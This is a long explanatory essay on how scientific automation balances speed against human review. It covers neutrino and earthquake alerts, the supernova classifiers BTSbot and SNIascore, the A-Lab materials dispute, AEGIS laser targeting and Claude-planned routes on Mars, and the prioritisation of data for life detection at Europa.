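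Reviewers at IceCube can remove obvious faults and improve the estimate of a neutrino's direction, but they often cannot tell whether it came from deep space, because a neutrino made by a cosmic ray in the Earth's atmosphere can leave exactly the same track. IceCube therefore publishes each alert with a probability that the neutrino came from deep space, and sorts alerts into two classes, in which that probability averages about 50% and 30%. Astronomers can then decide which alerts are worth their telescope time, and IceCube does not need to retract an alert if the neutrino came from the atmosphere.

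### Earthquake warnings leave no time for a reviewer

Earthquake warnings involve the same choice, with much less time to make it. An earthquake's P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and its S-waves at about 3.5, but the S-waves usually do most of the damage. Software detects the P-waves at the nearest stations and warns people farther away before the S-waves arrive.

If an alert goes out T seconds after an earthquake starts, everyone within about 3.5T kilometres feels the strong shaking before the alert arrives. For an alert sent after 10 seconds, that distance is 35 kilometres. Another 30 seconds for human review would extend it to 140 kilometres. In a moderate earthquake, most of the people in danger live closer than that, so the warning would reach them too late.

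On 4 December 2025, the US Geological Survey's ShakeAlert system warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, although no earthquake had occurred. The agency cancelled the report, but the alert had already reached people's phones.

The practical way to guard against such false alerts is to require more stations to agree before the software sends one, much as the supernova network does. But each second of waiting adds 3.5 kilometres to the radius of the area that gets no warning.

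## Supernova surveys and a robotic laboratory: no reviewer before the claim

Earthquake alerts go out without a reviewer because there is no time. The Bright Transient Survey, which uses the Zwicky Transient Facility, has more time, since most supernovae brighten over days or weeks. It has still automated much of its reviewers' work, because the work is repetitive and most mistakes do little harm. The survey tries to take a spectrum of every explosion in another galaxy that reaches magnitude 18.5 (smaller numbers are brighter). Nearly all of these are supernovae, and by October 2023 the survey had publicly classified more than 8,300 of them.

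### From a detection to a public classification

The facility's public survey produces more than 100,000 alerts a night. A filter removes most artefacts, many variable stars and asteroids, and anything fainter than magnitude 19. About 50 new candidates remain each night, of which about seven are bright supernovae. Human scanners used to look through all the candidates to find the bright supernovae.

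Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot*, describe the neural network that can now do this job. BTSbot takes the same three kinds of image cutout as Rubin's classifier, plus 25 numbers, such as the distance to the nearest catalogued object and the time since the first detection. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the object is, or will become, a bright supernova. It has to separate supernovae from flaring stars and active galaxies, and predict whether a supernova that is still brightening will reach magnitude 18.5.

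Under the original criteria, the software saves an object to the survey's catalogue and requests a spectrum when at least two of the object's alerts score 0.5 or more at magnitude 19 or brighter. If any alert is at magnitude 18.5 or brighter, the request becomes more urgent. The software doesn't make a request if the object already has a spectrum or a classification. The web page that scanners already use shows everything the software has done, and scanners can change its requests. After a few months, the team replaced these criteria with others that favour purity, so that BTSbot would need less supervision.

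The software also reports the object to the Transient Name Server, the official public register. The SED Machine, a robotic spectrograph on a 60-inch telescope at Palomar Observatory in California, then takes the object's spectrum, and another program processes the raw data. A classifier called SNIascore checks whether the spectrum belongs to a Type Ia supernova. If the classifier's confidence is high enough, the system posts the classification on the register.

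SNIascore is a selective classifier, so it leaves doubtful spectra to people or to other software. According to *SNIascore* (2021), it classifies more than 80% of the survey's Type Ia spectra, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

### BTSbot against the scanners

The team tested BTSbot on past objects it had kept out of the training data, about a tenth of its collection. It then ran BTSbot on candidates from 19 August to 29 September 2023, just before the software went into service and could influence the scanners' choices.

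| | Past objects | August–September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 98.7% |
| Purity, all requests | 84.6% | 81.0% |
| Purity, urgent requests | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Median time of saving, compared with scanners | 55 minutes earlier | 76 minutes later |
| Median time of requesting a spectrum, compared with scanners | 21 minutes earlier | 24 hours later |

The purity figures make BTSbot look worse than it is, because they count a real supernova that peaks slightly below the brightness limit as a mistake. The survey often wants spectra of those too. In August and September, 16 of BTSbot's 184 selections (9%) were not supernovae, compared with 11 of the 327 objects (3%) for which scanners requested spectra. The scanners were still clearly better at avoiding false candidates by this measure. Most of BTSbot's mistakes were active galaxies and cataclysmic variables, which are pairs of stars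 that flare up.

BTSbot's perfect recall on past objects should be treated with some caution. The purity figures imply that the test included about 500 bright supernovae, so the software could still miss up to 0.6% of bright supernovae in general. The team also excluded 59 objects with only one usable alert, which could never have met the two-alert rule. Most importantly, scanners had originally saved every supernova in the test, so it can't reveal any that both the scanners and the software would miss. An earlier estimate put the scanners' recall at 99.6% or more.

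BTSbot works every night without human scanners, but the evidence on whether it is faster than they are is mixed. An early version, described in *BTSbot* (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2023), appeared to be 7.4 hours faster than the scanners, but the later tests put it between an hour faster and a day slower. The researchers attribute the slower result partly to the small sample and partly to extra images that the scanners could see and BTSbot could not. The scanners were also hard to beat because some lived in Europe, where it is daytime during much of the Californian night.

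The largest differences in timing came from unusual objects. Among the past objects, BTSbot saved six at least a week before the scanners did and 11 at least a week after. It tended to be faster with supernovae near the centre of a galaxy or with no visible galaxy nearby, which scanners were slower to accept, and slower with gradual explosions that scanners had recognized from faint early detections.

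Images improved performance surprisingly little. A simpler network that used only the 25 numbers found 99.8% of the past bright supernovae, and its purity for urgent requests was 91.2%, less than two percentage points below BTSbot's.

### SN 2023tyk and two hundred others

SN 2023tyk, a Type Ia supernova, was the first to go from detection to public classification with no human action at any step. More than a dozen others followed by December 2023. Rehemtulla and colleagues reported more than 200 since then in their review published two years later.

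The survey finds about 1,100 bright supernovae a year, and the automatic chain handled 200 in two years, or about a tenth. In 2024 the team estimated that the chain could handle more than half if nobody scanned. The gap probably reflects the scanners' continued work and the stricter criteria more than software failures, but the team does not say how much each contributed.

Two kinds of error can reach the public register. BTSbot can report something that is not a supernova, which the spectrum should reveal, or a classifier can assign the wrong type. *CCSNscore* (2024) describes a companion program for classifying supernovae from collapsing massive stars. It forecasts that each year about four Type Ia supernovae will be listed as another type, and about 17 supernovae from collapsing stars will be listed in the wrong one of two groups, those with hydrogen in their spectra and those without.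 Together, these errors affect about 2% of the bright supernovae.

These are forecasts based on how the programs have performed, so they don't show how many errors people have found and corrected. Rehemtulla and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 automatic classifications later changed. To correct a classification, somebody has to look at the spectrum again or take a better one, and few astronomers are likely to do that for an ordinary supernova. An uncorrected error could still affect a study that counts supernovae by type.

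### Six minutes to a satellite

Speed matters more for very young supernovae than in the main survey. BTSbot-nearby, a version of the system for recent explosions in nearby galaxies, can request observations from NASA's Swift satellite. Swift began observing SN 2025qtt six minutes after the software discovered the supernova and requested the observation.

In an earlier case, in May 2023, the facility's telescope detected SN 2023ixf, in the nearby galaxy Messier 101, about 14 hours before anyone reported it. Minutes after the detection, an early version of BTSbot gave it a score of 0.84, but the software could not yet request a spectrum. The earliest published spectrum came less than an hour after the first public report. The team calculates that an automatic request could have produced one about ten hours sooner, while the explosion was changing fast.

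The survey's original criteria would not have achieved this, because they required two alerts, and the first hours of the explosion may be over by the time the second arrives. A rule for young supernovae must therefore let through more false alarms or exclude them another way, such as by considering only nearby galaxies.

### Where automation could fail

Finding bright supernovae is unusually easy to automate. The team had 5,206 confirmed examples for BTSbot, and a mistake usually wastes one spectrum on a small telescope. Observing the 16 objects in August and September 2023 that were not supernovae would have wasted about two spectra every five nights.

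High base rates also make SNIascore's public classifications more reliable. About 70% of the survey's bright supernovae are Type Ia. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the purity formula from the start gives

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3) = 99.5%.

If the same classifier were looking for a kind that made up 1% of the spectra, its purity would be only 45%.

If a completely new kind of explosion resembles an ordinary supernova in the images, BTSbot will probably request a spectrum. SNIascore should then leave it unclassified, so that a person makes the discovery, unless it assigns the wrong class with high confidence. If the explosion looks unusual, BTSbot may give it a low score, and nobody will take a spectrum. An explosion that fades before the telescope returns will not produce a second alert.

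Scanners can catch some of these cases as long as they keep looking at the 50 nightly candidates. If they stopped, the survey would have no record of what BTSbot missed, and any new version trained on the survey's catalogue would learn to miss the same things. Rehemtulla and colleagues consider a complete switch to automated scanning unlikely and "not necessarily desirable", and suggest that scanners could use the time saved to look for rare or very young events.

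### How Rubin's brokers and volunteers divide the work

The Rubin Observatory cannot rely on scanners in the same way, because it produces at least ten times as many alerts. Its seven brokers offer different tools. For example, ALeRCE and Fink run classifiers for particular kinds of object, while ANTARES lets astronomers write their own filters. Rehemtulla and colleagues note that many of the brokers' services overlap and suggest that each broker specialize.

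Volunteers in Difference Detectives, Rubin's Zooniverse project, supply labels for training Rubin's real/bogus classifier but don't vet new alerts before release. Supernova Hunters volunteers, by contrast, voted on each week's new candidates.

People still chose the targets in early follow-up with GOATS, the software that links a broker to the Gemini telescopes. The supernova spectra they obtained show that the connections work, but not whether software could choose the targets as well.

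Most of Rubin's supernovae will never have a spectrum, because even new instruments such as DESI and 4MOST, which can take spectra of many objects at once, cannot keep up. Astronomers will have to classify these supernovae from changes in brightness, and researchers have tested most of the software for this only on simulated data. A survey that automated its claims about them would lack the spectra that expose BTSbot's mistakes.

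### A laboratory that graded its own products

Chemists have a similar backlog. Databases each list about 100,000 compounds that calculations predict to be stable, and chemists have time to try only a few of those that nobody has made. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to try them faster. In 2023 its team announced that it had made 41 new materials, out of 58 it attempted, in 17 days (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*).

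A robot arm carries each sample through the process. Machines weigh and mix the powdered ingredients, heat them in a furnace, crush the product and place it in an X-ray instrument. The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart only at angles θ for which

λ = 2d sin θ,

or at which a whole number of wavelengths fits in the same way. The result is a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged.

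Nobody has a measured pattern for a compound that has never been made, so the software calculated one from the predicted structure. It then looked for a mixture of crystals that could explain the measured peaks. A method called Rietveld refinement adjusts the amounts and dimensions of the crystals in the mixture until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is

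R = √[Σw(measured − calculated)² / Σw(measured)²],

where the sums cover every measured angle and w gives more weight to the more precise measurements. If the best mixture contained enough of the target, the software counted a success. If not, it could try a different recipe.

A low R shows that a mixture could have produced the pattern, but other mixtures might fit just as well. The X-ray pattern also doesn't directly show which elements are present, because different compounds can have almost the same structure.

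### What outside chemists found

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the claim in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They concluded that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds with a disordered arrangement of atoms. According to a later account by Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Leeman's group found that most of the others had also been reported before and that none of the 41 was new.

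Suppose a predicted crystal has two metals in alternating positions, and a disordered version has the same metals placed at random in those positions. Both versions have the same composition and nearly the same strong diffraction peaks, but the ordered one also has some weaker peaks because its pattern repeats over a longer distance. If software fits only the ordered version to a disordered sample, it can still get a fairly good match and report that it has found the predicted crystal.

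In an example from their own laboratory, Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium in which the molybdenum and iridium atoms should have occupied separate positions. That arrangement would have produced an extra peak at 23.6° on the instrument's scale. Their sample produced no peak there, so the two metals had mixed.

They tried to make 34 predicted compounds, including this one, by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three formed with a predicted ordered structure and had not been reported before. A fourth had a structure nobody had described, but a 1974 paper had already included its composition. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structures.

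The A-Lab used a different method and different kinds of compound, so its true success rate could be much higher than 3 in 34. Success rates in other studies vary widely. One group made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted in a well-understood chemical family, while another made none of its 15.

People also had difficulty checking whether a compound was new. Di Gianluca and colleagues had screened out known compounds mainly by using databases, but a more thorough literature search later showed that three of the compounds they had made were already known. One was in a standard catalogue of crystals, although the database they had used listed it as theoretical. A laboratory can therefore identify its product correctly and still be wrong to call it a discovery.

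### The correction

The A-Lab's team re-analysed its X-ray patterns by hand, and *Nature* published the results in 2026 after peer review. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues concede that readers could misinterpret the original claim of novelty, explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and judged that X-rays alone could not settle the other four.

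| Assessment | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | Target made, described as new | 41 of 58 |
| Outside re-analysis, 2024 | New to science | 0 |
| Correction, 2026 | Target made, including partly disordered versions; new to the prediction software | 36 of 57 |

The software's purity was therefore at least 90% by the team's revised standard and zero by the outside chemists'. Part of the dispute is about what the samples contained, but much of it is about whether a disordered version of a predicted crystal counts as that crystal. The team's standard may be good enough for judging whether the robots can follow and adjust recipes, but counting new materials requires the chemists' stricter one.

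A later review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), takes a similar view. It accepts that the laboratory ran its experiments automatically and used X-ray results to guide them, but relies on the correction for claims about what the laboratory made and whether any of it was new.

### Independent data

The supernova survey and the A-Lab both let software decide whether the target had been found, but only the survey then collected a different kind of evidence, a spectrum. BTSbot bases its choice on images and brightness, and the spectrum adds information about the object's chemical composition and motion. A star that flares up like a supernova in the images is likely to have a spectrum very different from a supernova's.

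In October 2023, about 22 of the 296 objects that BTSbot saved were not supernovae. If SNIascore mistakes 1% of such objects for Type Ia supernovae, the chance of at least one false classification among the 22 is about 20%. A second program that used the same images as BTSbot and had the same weaknesses might have accepted all 22.

The A-Lab used the same X-ray pattern to guide its search and to judge whether the search had succeeded. The software compared that pattern with one calculated from the prediction it was testing. Repeating the comparison, or using another program that also ignored disorder, would probably have led to the same mistake. The team's manual analysis also used the original patterns, which is why four cases remain unresolved.

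But the survey's final step has the same weakness. The spectrum independently tests BTSbot's choice, but SNIascore alone interprets the spectrum to determine the type it posts. To test the classification, the survey could ask people to classify a random sample of the spectra without seeing SNIascore's answer.

The right test for a new material depends on the suspected error. Measuring which elements are present can show that a product contains the wrong ones, but it can't distinguish ordered and disordered versions of the same compound. Telling those apart may require a better X-ray measurement or another technique, such as scattering neutrons from the sample, which can separate some elements that are hard to distinguish with X-rays.

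### How the laboratory checks its work in 2026

The A-Lab group has since developed software that presents several possible answers. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with a list of known crystals and builds up combinations one crystal at a time. It normally stops at five crystals, or when adding another no longer improves the fit enough. It then ranks all combinations that explain the pattern well and groups those that are nearly indistinguishable.

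If a chemist hopes to have made a single new compound, Dara can also show whether a mixture of known ones would fit the data equally well. A person can then choose between the explanations or order another measurement. Fei and colleagues warn that Dara is not meant to determine exactly which atoms occupy which positions. Experts therefore still have to answer that question, which was the main one in the 2023 dispute.

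The laboratory has also brought back human review. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), Walters, McDermott and colleagues used the A-Lab to heat 1,035 pairs of common ingredients and recorded whether they reacted. Experts verified every automated analysis and redid by hand any they thought Dara had got wrong. Two experts separately rated each of the 1,351 X-ray scans on a three-point scale, and a third settled any disagreement. The public data include the ratings and show whether software or a person produced each analysis, so outsiders can examine the experts' changes.

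This is much stronger than the software's verdict alone, but the experts assess Dara's proposed answer rather than first identifying the crystals independently. The mammogram experiments suggest that this could make some errors harder to notice. The project also makes a more modest claim than the 2023 paper. It reports which ingredients reacted, and *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) uses the results to predict the temperature at which a reaction will start. Neither purpose requires the product to be new.

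Another group has experts review its work both before and after the experiment. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), a language model searched the web to judge whether each candidate compound had probably been made before, and an expert then removed unrealistic or familiar candidates. After synthesis, software analysed the X-ray patterns and experts checked whether the target was present.

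A laboratory can wait for human review much more easily than an observatory trying to study a source before it fades. At the A-Lab's standard heating rates, a sample that needs 1,100°C spends about six hours in the furnace before it starts to cool, and the leftover powder is stored in a labelled vial. An expert can usually examine the result the next day without losing anything. Meanwhile, the software can choose the next recipe, since a wrong choice wastes only some ingredients and furnace time.

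## Rovers and spacecraft that cannot wait for Earth

A Mars rover may drive away before anyone on Earth sees the rocks around it, whereas a chemist can leave a powder on a shelf until an expert is free. A spacecraft near Jupiter or Saturn may record far more data than it can ever send to Earth. On both the rover and the spacecraft, software has to make some choices without human input, and people can review only the data they receive.

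### What a missed planning cycle costs

In May 2016, when Mars was unusually close, a radio signal took just over four minutes to reach it, according to *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. When the planets are far apart, a signal takes about 20 minutes. Mars's rotation also turns a rover away from Earth for part of each day, and people need time to study the images and write commands. Without these limits, even a delay of 20 minutes each way would allow dozens of exchanges a day.

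*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine for NASA's Perseverance rover. The team normally sends one set of commands early in each sol, the Martian day of 24 hours and 40 minutes. If the commands include a drive, the rover often arrives with time to spare, but scientists can't aim an instrument at a particular rock there because they haven't seen the place. They choose rocks from the new images and include them in the next set of commands, usually one sol later and sometimes more.

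In 2024 the rover drove 2.44 kilometres over 83 sols to Bright Angel, where it later found Cheyava Falls, a rock with possible signs of ancient life. During the drive, the team prepared 48 sets of commands and the rover used its laser on 112 targets. On average, each planning cycle took 1.7 sols, or about 43 hours, and produced 51 metres of driving and 2.3 laser targets. The mission loses roughly that much if it misses a cycle. Even a 40-minute round trip for the signal is less than 2% of the 43-hour cycle.

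The rover doesn't always lose a whole cycle. Scientists can measure a rock the next morning before the rover leaves, but this leaves less time for driving, so they sometimes have to skip the measurement when the drive is long. In those cases, the delay model gives a later measurement no value, so reviewing first is never the best choice.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, suggest comparing how long an opportunity lasts with how long help from Earth would take. If the opportunity would end first, the spacecraft should decide alone, though it should still be able to pause or consult people.

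Spacecraft can send only a limited amount of data to Earth, which makes the problem worse. In *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues point out that the distance rovers can drive has grown faster than the amount of data they can send back. Scientists may therefore never examine much of the ground a rover crosses.

### How AEGIS picks a rock

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is software that lets NASA's rovers choose rocks to study in the idle hours after a drive. It first ran on the Opportunity rover in 2010, where it aimed a camera. It has aimed a laser on Curiosity since 2016 and on Perseverance since 2022. The laser turns a tiny spot of rock into glowing gas, whose colours show which elements the rock contains.

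The rover first photographs the ground with its navigation cameras. A program called Rockster finds places where the brightness changes sharply, links them into edges and joins edges whose ends are close together. Some of these form closed outlines, mostly of rocks, although a small crater can produce one too. AEGIS measures the size, brightness, shape and distance of each outline, and removes any that are too small or out of the laser's range. It ranks the rest by how closely they match a profile scientists have set. Perseverance's usual profile favours pale outcrop, which is rock still in the place where it formed. The rover then fires its laser at the best match.

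Curiosity's slow processor takes between two and a half and seven and a half minutes to complete a full run of autonomous target selection. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes a run on 14 July 2016, when the rover had just driven 13 metres. Curiosity photographed its new surroundings and, less than half an hour later, had fired its laser at a grid of nine points on a rock.

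Two layers of checks keep AEGIS from damaging the rover. AEGIS excludes any target on or too near the rover, which the laser could damage, or too close to the Sun, whose light could damage the telescope. The rover's other software then checks every command and blocks unsafe ones. JPL reports that this second check has never blocked an AEGIS command on Perseverance.

The team also gave the software authority in stages. After engineers installed AEGIS on Curiosity in October 2015, they first had it process images and select targets under various conditions. Over several months they let it act on more of its own decisions, and they let it fire the laser only at the end (Francis and Estlin, 2018, *Automating Science on Mars*). *Space AI* (2025) describes such arrangements as typical of modern missions, which let software choose targets or adjust measurements only within limits people have authorised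 beforehand.

AEGIS can also correct the rover's aim at a target that a person has chosen. The aim is typically uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at a distance of 3 metres. Some of the mineral veins that interest geologists are less than 5 millimetres wide, so the laser can miss them. AEGIS takes a close-up image, finds the vein and adjusts the aim, which nobody on Earth could do in time.

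### Who decides which rocks are "preferred"

Before Curiosity had AEGIS, it sometimes fired its laser at a fixed angle after a drive. JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) reports that half of these blind shots hit soil. The table compares AEGIS's results with those its developers would expect from blind pointing.

| Curiosity | AEGIS | Blind pointing |
|---|---|---|
| First year, preferred material | over 93% | about 24% |
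| First four years, preferred material | over 86% | under 20% |
| First four years, any rock or outcrop | over 90% | under 40% |

The first row comes from *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) and covers 2.5 kilometres of driving. The rover used AEGIS only 54 times in that period, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The later decline from 93% to 86% doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse, because the preferred material was also harder to hit by luck.

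"Preferred" means the kind of material that the mission's scientists had asked for, so the scores measure how well the software follows their instructions, not how often it makes a discovery. The people who published the scores include AEGIS's developers and scientists who work with the laser instrument, and no independent group has a list of the most important rocks on Mars to compare the software's choices with.

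They also measure purity rather than recall. AEGIS gets a perfect score if it picks one of ten good outcrops in an image, even if a geologist would have noticed something much more interesting beside it. Estlin and colleagues tuned the Opportunity version to avoid false detections because each one wasted a measurement, and accepted that it would find fewer rocks.

The existing figures show how much the mission gains by using AEGIS instead of firing at random, but blind pointing is an easy standard to beat. To measure how much the mission loses by letting software choose instead of people, the team could give geologists the same navigation images, ask them to choose a target in a few minutes, and have other geologists judge both sets of choices without knowing who made them.

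AEGIS has nevertheless led people to several discoveries. One of its targets on Curiosity had the highest chlorine concentration the instrument had ever measured. On Perseverance, it chose the first rock in Jezero crater known to contain extra silica from an ancient hot-water system. The software selected these rocks for their appearance, without data on their chemistry. People recognised what was unusual from the measurements, and in some cases changed their plans for the following sol.

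Review after the measurement works well because an unwanted measurement does little harm. It uses some power and time that the rover might not have used otherwise, but scientists still decide whether to collect a sample or drive on. In one case, data from an AEGIS target showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry scientists wanted, so the rover left without spending a cycle on sampling.

The number of measurements rose too. According to JPL, Curiosity averaged 255 laser shots a sol before AEGIS and 311 afterwards, an increase of 22%. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a rise from 256 to 327, or 28%. Other changes in how the team ran the rover could account for part of either increase.

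By 11 May 2026, the AEGIS software had chosen 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. Its share on Curiosity is modest, since the rover's laser had already examined more than 1,400 targets in its first four years, according to JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own*. The team relied on AEGIS much more during Perseverance's long drive to Bright Angel, using it in 45 of the 48 sets of commands. It chose 56 of the 112 targets on that drive, including every target in 12 of the sets.

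AEGIS's failures on Perseverance have been fairly harmless. Where rocks are few, small and dark, it sometimes outlines a pale patch of soil between them and fires at that. Once, the rover stopped on a slope with the Sun in its camera's view, and AEGIS found no usable target. The team pointed the camera away from the west for the rest of that drive.

A more serious problem is that AEGIS may rank even a very strange rock low if nobody has thought to ask for that kind of rock. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection* addresses this with software that looks for unusual features instead. The researchers compared several methods on 6,630 possible targets from Curiosity's images and intended the result to complement AEGIS, not replace it.

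### Two drives planned by a language model

Choosing where to drive is riskier than choosing where to point a laser, because a bad route can end a mission. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and was never freed. People have traditionally planned each route for this reason as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose AI model. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude, running on Earth, used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then produced a path with waypoints. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, says Claude built the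 path from ten-metre segments and revised it several times.

Before sending the plans, engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. The rover's drivers also reviewed the route and made small changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow passage, so they divided the route more finely there. As with telescope candidates, the reviewers could add something because they had different evidence.

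JPL says that the model created the route without input from human planners. That description fits the draft better than it fits the commands the rover received. During the drives, the rover's own navigation software steered around obstacles between the waypoints, as it normally does.

Two successful drives are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, so they provide little evidence of how safe such routes would be without the checks. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, though the saving would be limited if every route still needed careful review. But review before a drive causes little extra delay, because the rover is waiting for its next commands anyway.

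Another human check limits how far the rover can go. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes an earlier drive of 655 metres, during which the uncertainty in the rover's position grew from zero to almost 33 metres, or 5% of the distance. At the time of the December drives, people still had to locate the rover on a map, which took a full communication cycle. JPL was developing software to do this on board.

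### From volcanoes on Earth to plumes at Europa

An eruption or a dust storm may be over before people can respond. NASA tested software for such events on Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in 2000 and retired in 2017. The software searched new images for volcanic heat, floods and changes in ice. If it found something, it could rearrange the satellite's schedule to photograph the place again on a later pass, without waiting for controllers.

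Earth was a convenient place to try this because a false detection wasted only one image, and people could compare the satellite's detections with reports from the ground. Estlin and colleagues mention related software that looked for clouds and dust devils (small whirlwinds) in images from the Mars rovers, but nobody on the ground there could confirm what it found.

NASA's Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024, should reach Jupiter in 2030 and fly past its icy moon Europa dozens of times. Researchers have developed software that could search the data from each flyby for warm spots, unusual minerals and plumes of material rising from the surface. The spacecraft would pass too quickly to observe a detected feature again and would not return for weeks. The software could move the relevant data to the front of the transmission queue so that people would see them before the next flyby. A false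 detection would delay other data without destroying them.

### Data that may never reach Earth

Changing the order of the queue matters more when the spacecraft can never send everything in it. Wronkiewicz and colleagues describe this problem for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, a set of prototype instruments that would look for microbes in water from moons such as Europa and Saturn's Enceladus. A 20-second video from one of its microscopes takes up 1.26 gigabytes. A proposed Europa lander would send data at 48 kilobits a second, so one video would take 58 hours of continuous transmission.

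Convincing evidence of life could require more than 10,000 times as much raw data as a mission can send. Ordinary compression reduces images by a factor of 50 at most before the damage becomes obvious, and scientists can often tolerate much less compression than that. Laser communication might carry up to 40 times as much data as current radio links, so the two together would increase the data a mission can return by a factor of 2,000 at most.

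Missions usually avoid the problem by recording only what they can send. One plan for a mission to Enceladus allows up to seven observations with most of its life-detection instruments in 176 days. Suppose one observation in 200 contains a clear sign of life. Seven observations would have a 3% chance of including one. If the lander made 1,000 observations instead, and its software recognised only half of those with clear signs of life, the chance of finding at least one would be 92%. A mission whose software misses half the evidence can therefore do much better than one that never records it, as long as the software doesn't miss every example for the same reason.

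One of the team's programs, HELM, looks for particles that swim. It removes the still background from each video, follows the particles that remain, and calculates 23 measures of their motion. These include speed, how sharply a particle turns, and how much longer its path is than a straight line. A classifier then estimates the probability P that each particle is moving by itself and not just drifting. HELM scores the whole video by its five best tracks:

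score = (P₁d₁ + P₂d₂ + … + P₅d₅) / 5n,

where d is the number of frames in which a particle is visible and n is the number of frames in the video. Suppose that a video shows five drifting particles throughout, each with P = 0.05. Its score is 0.05. If one of the five is instead a likely swimmer with P = 0.9, visible for half the video, the score rises to 0.13.

A second program, FAME, looks for particles that glow under a laser, as chlorophyll does, or as parts of a cell do when the team adds a dye. A third, JEWEL, uses the scores to decide what to send first. In a simplified form, its rule is

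priority = score × quality × (1 − αS),

where quality is lower for faulty recordings, S is the similarity to the closest match already sent, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that scientists choose. With α = 1 and perfect quality, a video that scores 0.8 but is 90% similar to an earlier one has a priority of 0.08. An unfamiliar video that scores 0.2 and is only 10% similar to anything sent has a priority of 0.18, so it goes first.

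This prevents repeated views of the same microbe from taking up all the transmission capacity. But the last factor can only lower a score, so a video with a score near zero stays near the bottom of the ranking, however strange it is. Both microscopes could record a microbe that neither swims nor glows, and scientists would still be unlikely to see it. The instruments that analyse the water's chemistry might detect it, which is one reason to carry several kinds of instrument. Scientists could also ask the software for the observations least like those they already have.

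Wronkiewicz and colleagues assume that a sample with life in it contains many organisms, so the software only needs to send some compelling examples. If it had a 30% chance of recognising each organism, it would miss every organism in a sample of ten only 3% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, but ten organisms of an unfamiliar species might all move in the same unfamiliar way.

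A false detection also matters less here than in most searches. Sending a video of drifting dirt does no harm by itself and may help scientists understand the sample. But if so many false detections fill the link that the one good video is not sent, the team treats the loss as effectively infinite.

The team tested the system for a week at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California. Several hours of video from one microscope contained only two organisms that were unmistakably swimming, visible for 12 seconds in total. Using HELM's summaries, people found them in about ten minutes. This shows how much searching the software can save, but not how many other organisms it missed.

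The lake water also contained far more particles than the designers had planned for, and HELM had trouble following them because their paths kept crossing. The software's automatic checks alerted the team to the crowding on the first day. Scientists later diluted a sample, but an instrument fault prevented them from recording it properly. On a distant moon, a similar problem could affect every observation until people noticed it and sent new instructions.

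To test the tracking more systematically, the team simulated 360 videos with different numbers of particles and amounts of noise. The simulated swimmers moved like *Chlamydomonas*, a common green alga. As with planted supernovae, good results on familiar examples are weaker evidence of how well the method would work on unfamiliar ones, such as life that evolved elsewhere.

### Safeguards against a missed discovery

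The most useful safeguard is to send a small summary of every observation, including those that the software rates as uninteresting. HELM can reduce a whole video to a single image in which colour shows when each spot changed most. A drifting particle leaves a straight streak, while a swimmer may leave a curve or a zigzag. People could still use these images at Mono Lake when the tracking worked poorly, because the images don't depend on accurate tracking.

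Wronkiewicz and colleagues recommend several overlapping summaries that rely on different methods, along with estimates of uncertainty and small pieces of the original images. Scientists can then compare the summaries and reanalyse the image pieces as their methods improve.

A mission could also send a random sample of the observations that its software ranked lowest. If a share q of them contained something important, a sample of n would include at least one with probability

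1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A random sample of 20 rejected observations has an 88% chance of including at least one that the software wrongly rejected if the error rate is one in ten, but only a 2% chance if it is one in a thousand. Random samples can therefore reveal a common fault, such as a badly focused microscope that hides most swimming organisms, but will probably miss a unique event. Small summaries also help, because a mission can send far more of them than complete videos.

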